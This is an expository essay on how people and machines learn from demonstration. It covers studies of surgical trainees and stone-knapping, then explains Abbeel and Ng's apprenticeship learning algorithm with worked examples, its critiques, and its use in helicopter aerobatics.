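The robot records who is controlling it, so later researchers could measure trainees' practice directly. Guo, Elharake and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, analysed 59 lung operations performed at one American teaching hospital in 2022 and 2023. Senior trainees accounted for an average of 23 per cent of the time the instruments were in use, and junior trainees for 2 per cent. The senior trainee accounted for more than half of that time in only 6 of the 42 operations that included one.

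Senior trainees did 42 per cent of the work of dividing a ligament below the lung, but only 14 per cent of the work of freeing the pulmonary artery, where a slip could be disastrous. The surgeons were grading tasks by risk, much as the Monrovia tailors did, but their trainees advanced to riskier work very slowly. Four of the eight senior trainees were visitors from another specialty, which probably lowered the average. Some of the researchers work for Intuitive Surgical, which makes the robot.

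Residents in a community training programme in Cincinnati got far more practice. Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024) collected 66 reports there for *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*. In the median operation with a senior resident, the resident did 51 to 75 per cent of the work at the console. Hernia repairs were the most common operation, and senior residents did a smaller share of the work in complex cases.

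Yoder and colleagues had also asked residents how much they had done in the six months before the study, and the typical answer was a quarter or less. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most of the later reports came from senior residents, while the earlier survey covered everyone. Still, they are a reason for caution about interviews in which residents say they hardly ever get to operate. Beane also watched operations, so his finding does not rest only on residents' memories, but it may describe elite hospitals and difficult operations better than it describes robotic surgery in general.

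A robot can even help trainees learn. In the talk on Amara, Beane gives the example of bomb disposal. A technician used to walk up to the bomb while a junior officer watched from hundreds of feet away. Now the two sit side by side in a protected truck, and the junior officer drives a remote-controlled robot while the expert talks. Beane says trainees now learn better than before. He offers this as one clear case, without measurements, but it shows that the da Vinci's effect on training came from how hospitals used it as well as from the machine.

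### Five ways to learn to strike a flake

Neither the butchers nor the surgeons were in an experiment, so nobody could vary one loss at a time. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) came closer to doing this in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*. They tested 184 students at the University of St Andrews to investigate whether early humans needed teaching or language to pass on stone toolmaking.

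Participants had to strike sharp flakes off a lump of flint, called a core, with a hammerstone. Each participant first spent five minutes trying out ready-made flakes on leather and wood to find out what made a good one. They then had five minutes to learn, with their own core and hammerstone to practise on. Finally, they had up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as they could from a fresh core, after which they tutored the next participant. A trained experimenter tutored the first person in each chain.

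Morgan and colleagues assigned participants at random to five conditions. In the first, which they call reverse engineering, learners saw only the flakes their tutor had made. In the second, they also watched the tutor at work but could not interact. In the third, the tutor could slow down, turn to give a better view and adjust the learner's grip. The fourth added gestures, and the fifth added speech. The researchers paid participants partly by results. Where teaching was allowed, tutors earned more if their pupils did well. Tutors whom pupils could only watch earned more for making good flakes themselves, so the payment gave them no reason to teach.

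The team weighed, measured and graded more than 6,000 pieces of flint. They used six measures of performance: the number of usable flakes, the total quality of the flakes, the share that were usable, the number of usable flakes per minute, the chance that a blow produced a usable flake, and how much of the core the participant used up. The table gives their estimates for three of these measures for the first learner in a chain.

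| What the learner had, besides a core and hammerstone | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor's finished flakes | 15.8 | 55% | 3% |
| A view of the tutor at work | 18.3 | 58% | 4% |
| Slower demonstrations and help with grip | 19.6 | 72% | 6% |
| Gestures as well | 21.7 | 72% | 7% |
| Speech as well | 25.2 | 73% | 10% |

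Watching a tutor hardly helped. The small gains in the second row are well within the uncertainty of the estimates, and Morgan and colleagues found little evidence on any of the six measures that watchers did better than people who had seen only finished flakes. Simple teaching clearly raised the share of usable flakes. Total quality clearly improved only when tutors could gesture or speak, and the rate of production clearly improved only when they could speak.

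The researchers suspect that a blow with a hammerstone is too quick for an observer to see what matters, such as exactly where it lands and the angle of the edge it strikes. A tutor can slow the blow down or point to the right spot. A tutor who can speak can also name the angle, so the pupil knows to look for it and can later tell someone else.

The advantage of teaching did not last. Each learner passed on less than they had received, and by the fifth person in a chain all five groups performed about equally well. Advice about the angle disappeared quickly, while advice about striking near the edge lasted longer. Morgan and colleagues attribute the losses to the very short learning time. With longer practice between lessons, people might have kept more of what they were taught, and watching might have shown some benefit too.

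This is good evidence that, over five minutes of stone-knapping, watching adds very little for someone who can already practise and has a finished example to hand. No participants watched without practising, so it isn't evidence about people who do. It also doesn't isolate the value of responding to a pupil's mistakes, because the third condition allowed tutors both to correct mistakes, such as by adjusting a pupil's grip, and to give a better demonstration by slowing down or turning round.

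The experiment also had only six chains in each condition. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* notes this small number and expresses doubt that speech gave a significant advantage, although Morgan and colleagues report strong evidence that it beat gestures alone. The dispute matters for theories of language but less here, because the gap between being shown and merely watching does not depend on it.

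### What people pick up without being taught

How much people can learn by watching depends heavily on the task. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment by Caldwell and colleagues in which people learned simple knots by watching someone tie them or even by looking at the finished knot. Only complex knots required active teaching. A learner can examine a simple knot while it stays still and see most of how it was tied, whereas a stone flake shows very little of the hammer blow that made it.

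Brown and Duguid (1996), in *Stolen Knowledge*, argue that people often learn better when nobody sets out to teach them. Their title comes from the Indian poet Rabindranath Tagore. A great musician staying in his family's house decided to teach him music, and Tagore says he learned nothing as a result. But he picked up "a certain amount of stolen knowledge" by listening when the musician played for his own pleasure or for guests. Brown and Duguid think the lessons broke music into exercises, and that Tagore could hear what the exercises were for only when the musician played.

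Brown and Duguid's other example is driving. People who cannot work a video recorder learn to control a car in traffic, often with little instruction. They attribute this to the years that nearly everyone who learns to drive has spent as a passenger. A new driver already knows what junctions are for, how close cars normally get to one another and what an annoyed motorist does.

Watching teaches people what a task is and what counts as doing it normally, which helps explain why showing a teenager how to drive works as well as it does. A demonstration that lasts a few minutes adds to thousands of hours in the back seat. But the teenager still has to learn to steer. Similarly, the Yucatec girls who grew up around midwives knew how a birth should go long before they delivered a baby.

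Tagore's remark is one man's memory of his childhood, and he does not say in it whether he later tried to sing or play what he had overheard. Brown and Duguid do not present it as proof. They conclude that people can steal knowledge only where real work is going on within reach, so employers and designers should let learners see as much of that work as possible. This fits the butchers well, since they had nothing to steal at the wrapping machine. The surgeons are a weaker fit because they could watch entire operations from a console, and most still could not perform one afterwards.

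These cases may differ because watching is a good way to learn what people do and in what order, but a poor way to learn movements that the observer cannot see or has never tried to make. Residents, for example, may have known which piece of tissue came next. The studies do not test this explanation directly, because none measured observers' knowledge separately from their skill.

### Sharp flakes and good conduct

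All three studies are about skill, and watching may work better or worse for learning values. Much good conduct is physically easy, like leaving a neighbour's customer alone, so a newcomer who sees what others do can do the same. But a newcomer who has misjudged what the group permits cannot discover the mistake alone, the way a stone-knapper can by trying a flake on leather.

The surgical residents did learn that they could operate with less supervision than the rules required, provided the results were good. Beane writes that these practices were not openly discussed, "let alone punished or forbidden." He did not study how residents learned what they could get away with, but they must have inferred at least part of it from their seniors' silence. A video of one of these operations would not show that the surgeon in charge was in another room, or that everyone knew and said nothing.

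## The 2004 apprenticeship learning algorithm

The program that Abbeel and Ng built could drive in a simulator without limit, but it had only two minutes of a person's driving to compare with its own. Surgical residents were in nearly the reverse position, because they could watch a robotic operation for hours but rarely got to practise. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly measures how the program's driving differs from the expert's, constructs a reward function that favours whatever the expert does more of, and has the program practise until it scores well.

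### Features and averages

The method starts from a list of features, which are measurements that a reward might depend on. Each feature has a value between 0 and 1 in every situation. For example, one feature could be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, and another could be 1 when no other car is close. The symbol φ stands for the list of values in a given situation.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward function is a weighted sum of these features, R = w·φ, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. If the weights are 0.7 for the right lane and 0.3 for keeping clear of other cars, a moment in the right lane with no car nearby is worth 1, and one in the same lane close behind a lorry is worth 0.7. The program is given the features but not the weights. Weights can be negative, and their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps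 all rewards on the same scale.

A policy's feature expectations, written μ, are the total amounts of each feature it produces on average, with later moments counting less. In symbols, μ = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)], where sₜ is the situation at time t and the discount γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, a feature that is always present adds up to 10 over an endless run. Dividing any feature's total by 10 then gives an average between 0 and 1, roughly the share of time the feature is present. The figures below are averages of this kind.

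Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, averaging the features and then applying the weights gives the same result as averaging the rewards, so a policy's average reward is w·μ. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same average reward whatever the weights are, even if they drive differently. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason for matching feature expectations, since an imitator that matches the demonstrator's will earn the same average reward even if nobody knows the reward function.

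The program estimates the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the recordings. This estimate requires only the situations the expert passed through, whereas behavioural cloning also requires a record of what the expert did in each one.

### The loop

The algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. Start with any policy, run it in the simulator and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores the best policy found so far by the widest possible margin.
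3. Stop if that margin is no larger than ε, a small number chosen beforehand.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Measure the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 does the inverse reinforcement learning by estimating a reward function under which the expert performs well. If the expert spends far more time in the right lane than any policy so far, the estimated function will reward driving in the right lane. The next policy may then go too far and never leave that lane. In the following round, the expert's advantage lies elsewhere, so the weights shift. The step caps the overall size of the weights, because otherwise simply doubling them would double the margin.

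Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always stops, after at most on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) rounds, where k is the number of features and ε is the permitted margin. This bound grows slightly faster than k as features are added, and slightly faster than 1/ε² as the margin shrinks.

When the loop stops, the program has a list of policies. For any weights within the cap, at least one policy on the list scores within ε of the expert. Which one depends on the expert's weights, which are unknown. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. A person can examine the policies and pick an acceptable one, or the program can calculate proportions in which to mix the policies so that the averages come as close as possible to the expert's. It then draws one policy at random in those proportions at the start of each run and follows it to the end. With k features, a mixture never needs more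 than k + 1 policies, so three are enough for two features.

Researchers still build on this loop. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025), for example, restates it and develops a version for quantum computers.

### An example with two features

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which a person can follow by hand. It tracks the averages of a mixture of the policies found so far, and sets the weights to the expert's averages minus the mixture's. The program finds the best policy for those weights, then adds it to the mixture in the proportion that brings the mixture's averages closest to the expert's.

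Suppose the two features are the share of time in the right lane and the share of time clear of other cars. The expert's averages are (0.6, 0.7), and the program starts with a policy at (0.2, 0.5). Only two other policies are available. The "lane-keeper", at (1.0, 0.4), never leaves the right lane but is often close to other cars. The "gap-keeper", at (0.3, 1.0), always stays clear of other cars but is seldom in the right lane.

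The first weights are 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.40 for the right lane and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.20 for keeping clear. The gap, the straight-line distance between the two points, is √(0.40² + 0.20²), or 0.45. Under these weights, the lane-keeper scores 1.0 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.48, the gap-keeper 0.32 and the starting policy 0.18. The lane-keeper has the highest score of the three, and it also scores higher than the expert, who gets 0.38.

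A mixture of 46 per cent lane-keeper and 54 per cent starting policy has averages of about (0.57, 0.45), the closest these two policies can get to the expert. This mixture spends nearly enough time in the right lane but drives too close to other cars, so the second weights are (0.03, 0.25). Under these weights, the gap-keeper scores highest, with 0.26 against the lane-keeper's 0.13. Giving it a 34 per cent share of the mixture moves the averages to about (0.48, 0.64).

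| Round | Weight on right lane | Weight on keeping clear | Gap to the expert | Best policy under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Lane-keeper |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Gap-keeper |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 | Lane-keeper |

These weights measure only where the mixture still differs from the expert. If they were read as the expert's values, they would imply that the right lane mattered twice as much as keeping clear in the first round, that keeping clear mattered about eight times as much as the lane in the second, and that the lane mattered more again in the third. The expert's recording was the same throughout, and only the mixture changed. With more rounds, the gap closes and both weights shrink to zero.

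In this example, a mixture of 7 per cent starting policy, 44 per cent lane-keeper and 49 per cent gap-keeper can match the expert exactly. But no single trip would resemble the expert's driving. On nearly half of the trips the car would stay in the right lane however close the traffic was, and on most of the others it would avoid traffic and largely ignore the lane. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes the general problem that several policies can have the same feature expectations.

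### Why a small gap is enough

Let the expert's unknown weights be w* and the expert's feature expectations be μE. The difference between the two average rewards is w*·μ − w*·μE, which equals w*·(μ − μE). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this difference is at most the length of w* times the length of μ − μE. The length of w* is at most 1 because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. So if the length of μ − μE is at most ε, the average rewards differ by at most ε.

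After the second mixture in the example, the gap was 0.14. If the expert cares only about the right lane, the expert averages 0.60 and the mixture 0.48. If the two features matter equally, the expert averages 0.65 and the mixture 0.56. The bound would hold even for an expert who disliked the right lane and had ended up there by accident. The program can therefore do nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standards, without finding out what the expert wants, provided that the expert's goal is a weighted sum of the listed features.

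The expert does not have to be good at the task either. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximize a reward, perhaps without success. In the example, at least one of the three available policies does better than the expert under any reward made from the two features, unless both weights are zero. The method would still match this expert.

The proof also accounts for errors in estimating the expert's averages from a limited number of recordings. Abbeel and Ng show that m recordings are enough if m is at least 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ), where δ is the accepted risk of failure. They stress elsewhere that this number depends on the number of features, not on the number of possible situations or the complexity of the expert's policy. This is an advantage over copying actions, since a highway has far more possible situations than features.

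With 15 features, the formula still calls for about 19,000 recordings to be 95 per cent sure of an average reward within 0.1 of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment had 15 features but used only one recording for each driving style. The formula gives a number that is always sufficient, and far fewer may be enough in practice, but the evidence that the method worked in the highway experiment has to come from the experiment's results, not the formula.

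### The gridworld

Abbeel and Ng first tried the algorithm on a gridworld, a simple artificial problem in which the learner moves around a board. Their board was 128 by 128 cells. The learner could try to move in any of four directions, but 30 per cent of attempts failed and produced a random move. They divided the board into 64 square regions and gave each region a feature that was 1 when the learner was in it. About one region in ten carried a reward of random size. The expert was a policy they computed to be optimal for those rewards.

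They compared their algorithm with three programs that copied the expert more directly. One repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random everywhere else. The other two worked out how often the expert chose each direction within a region. One of them picked directions at random with those frequencies, and the other always took the most common direction.

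In results averaged over 20 boards, the apprenticeship learning algorithm came close to the expert's score after only a few recordings, while the copying programs needed far more. The two that used a single rule for each region did better at first than cell-by-cell copying, but they never reached the expert's score because one rule was too crude for a region of 256 cells. When Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which regions carried rewards, but not how large the rewards were, their algorithm needed even fewer recordings.

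The comparison favours Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in several ways. The features matched the true reward exactly, because Abbeel and Ng had built the reward out of them. Their algorithm also had the exact rules of the board, including the chance of a failed move, which the copying programs did not use. For each run, they reported the best policy on the algorithm's list, which can be identified only by someone who knows the true reward. The experiment shows that few demonstrations are needed when someone has supplied the right features and a perfect simulator, but it gives little evidence about what happens when the features are wrong.

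### Five ways to drive

In the highway experiment, the car drove at a fixed 56 miles an hour, faster than all other traffic. The program could steer into any of three lanes or onto the grass on either side, and driving on the grass was sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features recorded the car's position across the road, and the other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each driving style.

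One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and otherwise preferred the right lane. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. A third kept to the right lane but swerved onto the grass to avoid cars, while a fourth drove on the grass and came back onto the road to hit them. The fifth stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, crashing into any that were in the way. The researcher was acting out these styles for the demonstrations, but the algorithm processes staged driving the same way as any other driving.

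The table shows some of the results, with shares of driving time rounded to the nearest 0.1 per cent. The last column gives the weight on collisions in the reward function that produced the chosen policy.

| Style | In collision: driver | In collision: program | In right lane: driver | In right lane: program | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.8% | 60.4% | −0.077 |
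| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, avoiding cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | −0.106 |
| Grass, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng could not report how well the program scored, because nobody had written down a true reward for any driving style. They judged that it had reproduced the character of all five styles, and the table mostly supports this. The match was loosest for the nasty driver, where the program spent slightly more time in collisions than the driver had.

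The second, fourth and fifth styles were undesirable ways to drive. Abbeel and Ng included such styles to see whether the algorithm would copy whatever it was given, and it did. A teenager whose instructor steered at other cars would know that something was wrong, after years of riding with drivers who didn't. The program had no other driving to compare with the demonstration, and the algorithm had no way to reject a demonstration.

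Abbeel and Ng point out that the weights usually made sense, though their theory does not guarantee this. The nice driver's reward function penalized collisions and favoured the right lane. The researcher had also preferred the middle lane to the left, but those two lanes got almost identical weights, 0.0078 and 0.0077. The fifth style's driver was indifferent to other cars, yet the reward function gave a small positive weight to hitting them.

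A small difference between the program and the expert can also matter. For the nice style, the driver's collision rate was zero and the program's was 0.0001, or one moment in 10,000. Suppose that each moment in the right lane earns one point and each moment in collision loses 10,000. The driver then averages about 0.6 points and the program about minus 0.4. The proof requires these weights to be scaled down until their sizes add up to 1. After that scaling, the two averages differ by only about 0.0001, so the program still counts as very close to the expert.

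*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) generalizes this objection. It argues that the guarantee tacitly assumes that the features are already scaled the way the true reward scales them. Otherwise, a policy can come very close to the expert's feature expectations and still perform far worse than the expert. Abbeel and Ng's inequality is still correct on its own scale. But a driver for whom crashes matter ten thousand times as much as lanes needs a far smaller gap than one who cares about both equally, and the guarantee doesn't show which kind of driver the program is learning from.

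### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Abbeel and Ng say in their abstract that "we may never recover the expert's reward function". This is because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, a point Russell made in 1998 and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch repeat in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, because it fits any behaviour. Requiring the reward to make some policies better than others rules it out, but many candidates remain. For example, doubling all the weights never changes which policy is best.

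People with different preferences can also behave identically because they choose among a limited number of options. In the worked example, an expert who always picks the lane-keeper from the three policies might care only about the right lane. The same choice is also best for a driver who cares more about keeping clear than about the lane, as long as keeping clear counts for no more than 7/6 as much. Telling these two drivers apart would require a new option, such as a policy that spends a little less time in the right lane but leaves much more space around the car.

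Rewards can also differ in ways that cancel out over time. For example, a driver might gain five points for entering the right lane and lose them when leaving it or ending the trip. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the total for any trip is unchanged, so the best way to drive stays the same. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an exact formula for a related case, in which the expert chooses better actions more often than worse ones but not always. Whatever number is assigned to each situation, some reward function has those numbers as the situations' long-run values and produces exactly the observed behaviour.

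For experts of this slightly random kind, Cao and colleagues show that one can recover the reward up to a constant by observing the same expert in sufficiently different environments, or with different discounts on future rewards. This assumes that the expert's reward stays the same across environments and that one knows how the expert chooses. If the expert makes mistakes of an unknown kind, that adds further ambiguity.

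*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that how much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Someone who only wants a good policy for the same highway can use any reward function that has the same best policies as the true one. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs even less, since it only matches averages. But if the highway gains a lane or the traffic speeds up, two reward functions that had the same best policies before may now have different ones, and Abbeel and Ng's proof does not cover that case.

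Learned weights can still be useful in new places. Abbeel and Ng later worked with Kolter to teach a four-legged robot to cross rough ground, using a reward with 25 features. They had it walk across one fairly simple board, labelled the best footholds (about 20), and learned the weights from those labels and the best path for its body. The robot then used the weights to plan routes over terrain it had not seen. This is some evidence that the weights captured what makes a good foothold, but placing feet well is a narrow task, and the researchers had chosen features with footholds in mind.

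### Doing better than the expert

A learner that matches a bad driver's averages will also drive badly. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that Abbeel and Ng's bound guarantees that the learner will do almost as well as the expert, but also "almost as badly".

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The learner picks a mixture of policies, and an imaginary opponent then picks the weights that make the learner do as badly as possible compared with the expert. The goal is to find the mixture that does best against this opponent. If the opponent may choose any weights, positive or negative, the learner can do no better than match the expert. So Syed and Schapire add information by defining every feature so that more of it is good, which rules out negative weights.

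In the worked example, suppose someone tells the program that time in the right lane and time clear of other cars are both good. A mixture of 46 per cent lane-keeper and 54 per cent gap-keeper has averages of about (0.62, 0.72), both better than the expert's. The program can now choose this mixture over an exact match, because it is better however the expert weighs the two. If the expert was trying to stay out of the right lane, the mixture could be worse than a match.

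To find such a mixture, their algorithm gives each feature a weight and solves for the best policy under those weights. It then lowers the weights of features on which that policy did well compared with the expert, so that the others count for more in the next round. At the end it mixes the policies from all rounds in equal proportions. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

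Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a driving simulator much like Abbeel and Ng's, with features that marked speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad. One expert drove at top speed without caring about collisions and had 1.1 per second. The projection method reproduced that rate exactly, while their algorithm also drove at top speed but had only 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection method copied this too, but their algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

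They then ran their algorithm with no expert, and it again drove at medium speed with no collisions and never left the road. The bad expert had made no difference visible in these figures, and the improvement came from the researchers' statement of what was good. The fast expert did affect the driving, though perhaps for the worse. The learner had to do at least as well as this expert even if only speed counted, so it drove fast and kept hitting cars.

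When nobody knows whether a feature is good or bad, the same paper includes both the feature and its negative. The learner then cannot do better than the expert, and the algorithm goes back to imitation.

### Imitation by way of a reward

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that the 2004 method is imitation even though it uses rewards. He describes the reward function as a classifier, a rule that sorts things into two kinds. In each round, one part of the program finds a rule that separates the expert's behaviour from everything the learner has tried. The other part looks for behaviour that the rule would classify as the expert's. The process ends when no rule of the permitted kind can separate the learner's behaviour from the expert's.

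On this reading, the learner will copy the expert's habits along with the skill. If the driver spends a tenth of the time in the left lane out of boredom, and there is a feature for the left lane, a learner that matches the driver perfectly will also spend a tenth of its time there. The algorithm cannot separate the driver's goals from incidental behavior, because both affect the averages in the same way.

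Christiano gives the example of a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner is unable to do. Collecting stars then becomes the clearest difference between the two, so the reward function may reward stars above everything else. A learner trained on it could spend the game chasing stars it cannot get and finish with very few points, even if it was capable of scoring as highly as the human. Abbeel and Ng's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the learner can find a very good policy for any weights. Christiano suggests that the human notice what distinguishes the learner from a human and stop collecting stars. The demonstrations would then depend on what the learner can do, unlike those in the 2004 experiments.

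He also writes that the method will never do better than the expert. That is true of a mixture that matches the expert's averages, but an individual policy in the mixture can do better, and Abbeel and Ng claim performance "comparable to or better than" the expert's. In the worked example, the lane-keeper averages 0.70 for someone who values both features equally, against the expert's 0.65. But a person would have to pick out that policy, and would need some idea of what the expert wanted.

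The program imitated the nice driver's averages rather than replaying the recording. The two-minute demonstration contained one particular pattern of traffic, and the program had to find its own way through others. The reward function and the simulator allowed it to choose different actions from the driver's. Christiano does not use the word "imitation" dismissively. He thinks that experts could use AI systems to help produce their demonstrations, so a program that imitated them would not be limited to unaided human ability, though he calls it an open question how far this could go. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, he suggests replacing the weighted sum with a neural network, which could detect differences that a weighted sum misses.

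### What people supply beforehand

Abbeel and Ng's program received a good deal more than a recording. People had to provide at least three things before it could start.

- **Features.** The researchers decided that lanes and distances were what mattered. A tailor's apprentice has to find out which properties of a seam other tailors care about, but the program had the equivalent from the beginning. If the true reward depends on something missing from the list, such as how frightened the other drivers are, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much that thing matters. Abbeel and Ng note that one could have a separate feature for every combination of situation and action, and so represent any reward at all. By their own formula, however, more features call for more recordings. One feature for each of the gridworld's 16,384 cells would raise the sufficient number from about 100,000 to about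 44 million, at the accuracy used above for the highway.

- **A simulator.** The program has to solve a new driving problem in every round, and some of its attempts will be terrible. It also needs to know how the other cars move. If the simulator is wrong about that, the program may match the expert in the simulator and not on a road. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to learn how the world works from the expert's recordings alone. Their program would treat every action that the expert rarely took as leading to a dead end, which keeps it close to familiar situations but requires very large numbers of recordings.

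- **An expert.** Someone has to decide whose behaviour to record, and the five driving styles show how much depends on this.

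## Robots that are shown again or corrected

Abbeel and Ng's driving program received one recording for each driving style, and nobody corrected its steering afterwards. Researchers have since found several ways to respond to a robot's mistakes, so machine apprentices, like human ones, can be corrected. Some programs receive more corrections in a few minutes than a tailor's apprentice probably gets in months.

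### What the helicopter pilot supplied

Abbeel and Ng later worked with a model helicopter at Stanford University. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, describe how it learned to perform flips, rolls and funnels on its own. In a funnel, the helicopter flies sideways in a circle, steeply tilted, with its nose or tail always pointing at the centre.

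The pilot first provided data about how the helicopter moves. The 2004 algorithm requires a simulator, and no textbook formula accurately predicts a helicopter's movements from its dimensions. So the pilot flew for five minutes, moving each of the four controls back and forth at different speeds. The program estimated from the recording how the helicopter accelerates, given its current motion and control positions. The pilot kept the helicopter upright because the sensors were less accurate upside down, so the program learned to simulate flips from flights without any flips.

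The researchers also tried to learn the reward function from the pilot. They used 24 features, such as the distance from the intended position, the size of the control movements and how abruptly those movements changed. They recorded a flight and ran the 2004 algorithm on it, but the weights it produced along the way were often unsafe to fly. An early policy that goes too far in one direction does no harm in a simulator, but it may crash a real helicopter.

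They therefore set the weights by hand. This took about an hour for the flip, after which the simulated helicopter could flip indefinitely. But the real helicopter oscillated, which it had not done in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty for abrupt control changes. They say this followed the philosophy of inverse reinforcement learning but not its strict formulation.

This is fairly close to what a master does, because someone watched an attempt, compared it with the expert's and made a change. But the engineers changed the reward function itself. A flying instructor can tell a pupil to move the stick more gently, but cannot directly adjust how much the pupil cares about moving it gently.

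A later version also learned which path to fly. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng started with 20 minutes of general flight data. For each new manoeuvre, they collected about ten demonstrations and typically kept the best five. Even an expert pilot rarely flies a manoeuvre perfectly, so the program treated each recording as a flawed attempt at a single intended path and estimated that path.

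The program stretched and compressed the recordings in time until they lined up, while searching for a path that was consistent with how the helicopter moves. Simply averaging the recordings would not have worked, because the pilot flew some flips faster than others. Two seconds into a flip, the helicopter might be upside down in one recording and still on its side in another. The average might also be a path that no helicopter could fly.

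The engineers then chose a reward function that penalised departures from this path. They found that many reward functions worked well, probably because the path was close to one the helicopter could actually fly. They could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. It even learned one called chaos, often considered the hardest, from demonstrations of flips. The inferred path is an intention only in a limited sense, since it describes where the pilot meant to fly but not why.

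Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* names the pilot as Garett Oku and reports that the robot "learns by observing an expert". Engineers selected the demonstrations, decided what to measure and chose the reward, but the title and the quoted phrase give little idea of that work.

The helicopter surpassed its teachers in some respects. In the 2006 tests, it flew twelve circuits of a funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can sustain this for one or two circuits at most.

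### Learning from failed flights

When a test flight went badly, the program learned from that flight. *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) describes the method. A teacher first demonstrates the task, and the program uses the recordings to build a simulator. It finds the best policy in that simulator and tries it on the real system. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the program stops. Otherwise it adds the recording of the failed attempt to the data, improves the simulator and tries again, without further demonstrations from the teacher.

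Abbeel and Ng prove that this works within a limited number of rounds, assuming that the reward function is known. The program chooses the policy that scores best in its simulator, so that policy scores at least as well there as the teacher's. If it then does clearly worse than the teacher in reality, the simulator's predictions must be inaccurate for one of the two policies. The simulator is based on plenty of data about the teacher's runs, so the inaccurate predictions must be those for the program's policy. The failed attempt therefore passed through situations that the simulator predicted inaccurately, and the recording supplies data about those situations. This can happen only a limited number of times before the simulator is accurate enough.

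The proof depends little on the teacher's skill. Even bad demonstrations are enough if they pass through the situations a good policy would visit, because the program uses them to learn how the system behaves.

The scheme was meant to be safer than existing methods, which deliberately sent a system into unfamiliar situations to see what would happen. Abbeel and Ng's program always makes its best attempt at the task. Abbeel and Ng mention that their own first crash happened when a human pilot, exploring the helicopter's limits, pushed the sticks to their extremes and the rotor head came apart in mid-air. In the 2006 work, the first simulator was good enough for flips and rolls, but the funnels took two rounds of improvement.

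This program learns from failed flights without anyone telling it what it did wrong. It can do so because it already has a reward function, which measures how badly each flight went. In this respect it is closer to the stone-knapper who tests a flake on leather than to a weaver whose mother corrects her by moving her hand.

In other versions, the teacher can demonstrate again. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, describes an earlier arrangement in which the teacher may perform the task after the learner attempts it, beginning from the same starting point. This can save a lot of work. A learner working alone on a combination lock with 20 switches might have to try more than a million settings, but a single demonstration reveals the right one.

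A teacher who demonstrates after every poor attempt will also give many unnecessary demonstrations, since the learner might soon have found the answer alone. Walsh and colleagues therefore have the learner predict its score before each attempt. If the prediction is well below what the teacher could achieve, the teacher demonstrates, because the learner may otherwise never try the action that would work. If the learner predicts a high score, the teacher doesn't demonstrate, even if the prediction is wrong, because the learner will discover the error by trying its plan.

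### Why copying drifts

In behavioural cloning, or plain copying, the program has no simulator or reward function to practise with. Suppose it learns from a recording of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. If it steers slightly wrong and the car ends up half a metre to the left, the recording contains no example of steering back, because the driver was never there. The program's next action is closer to a guess, and it may take the car still further from anything in the recording.

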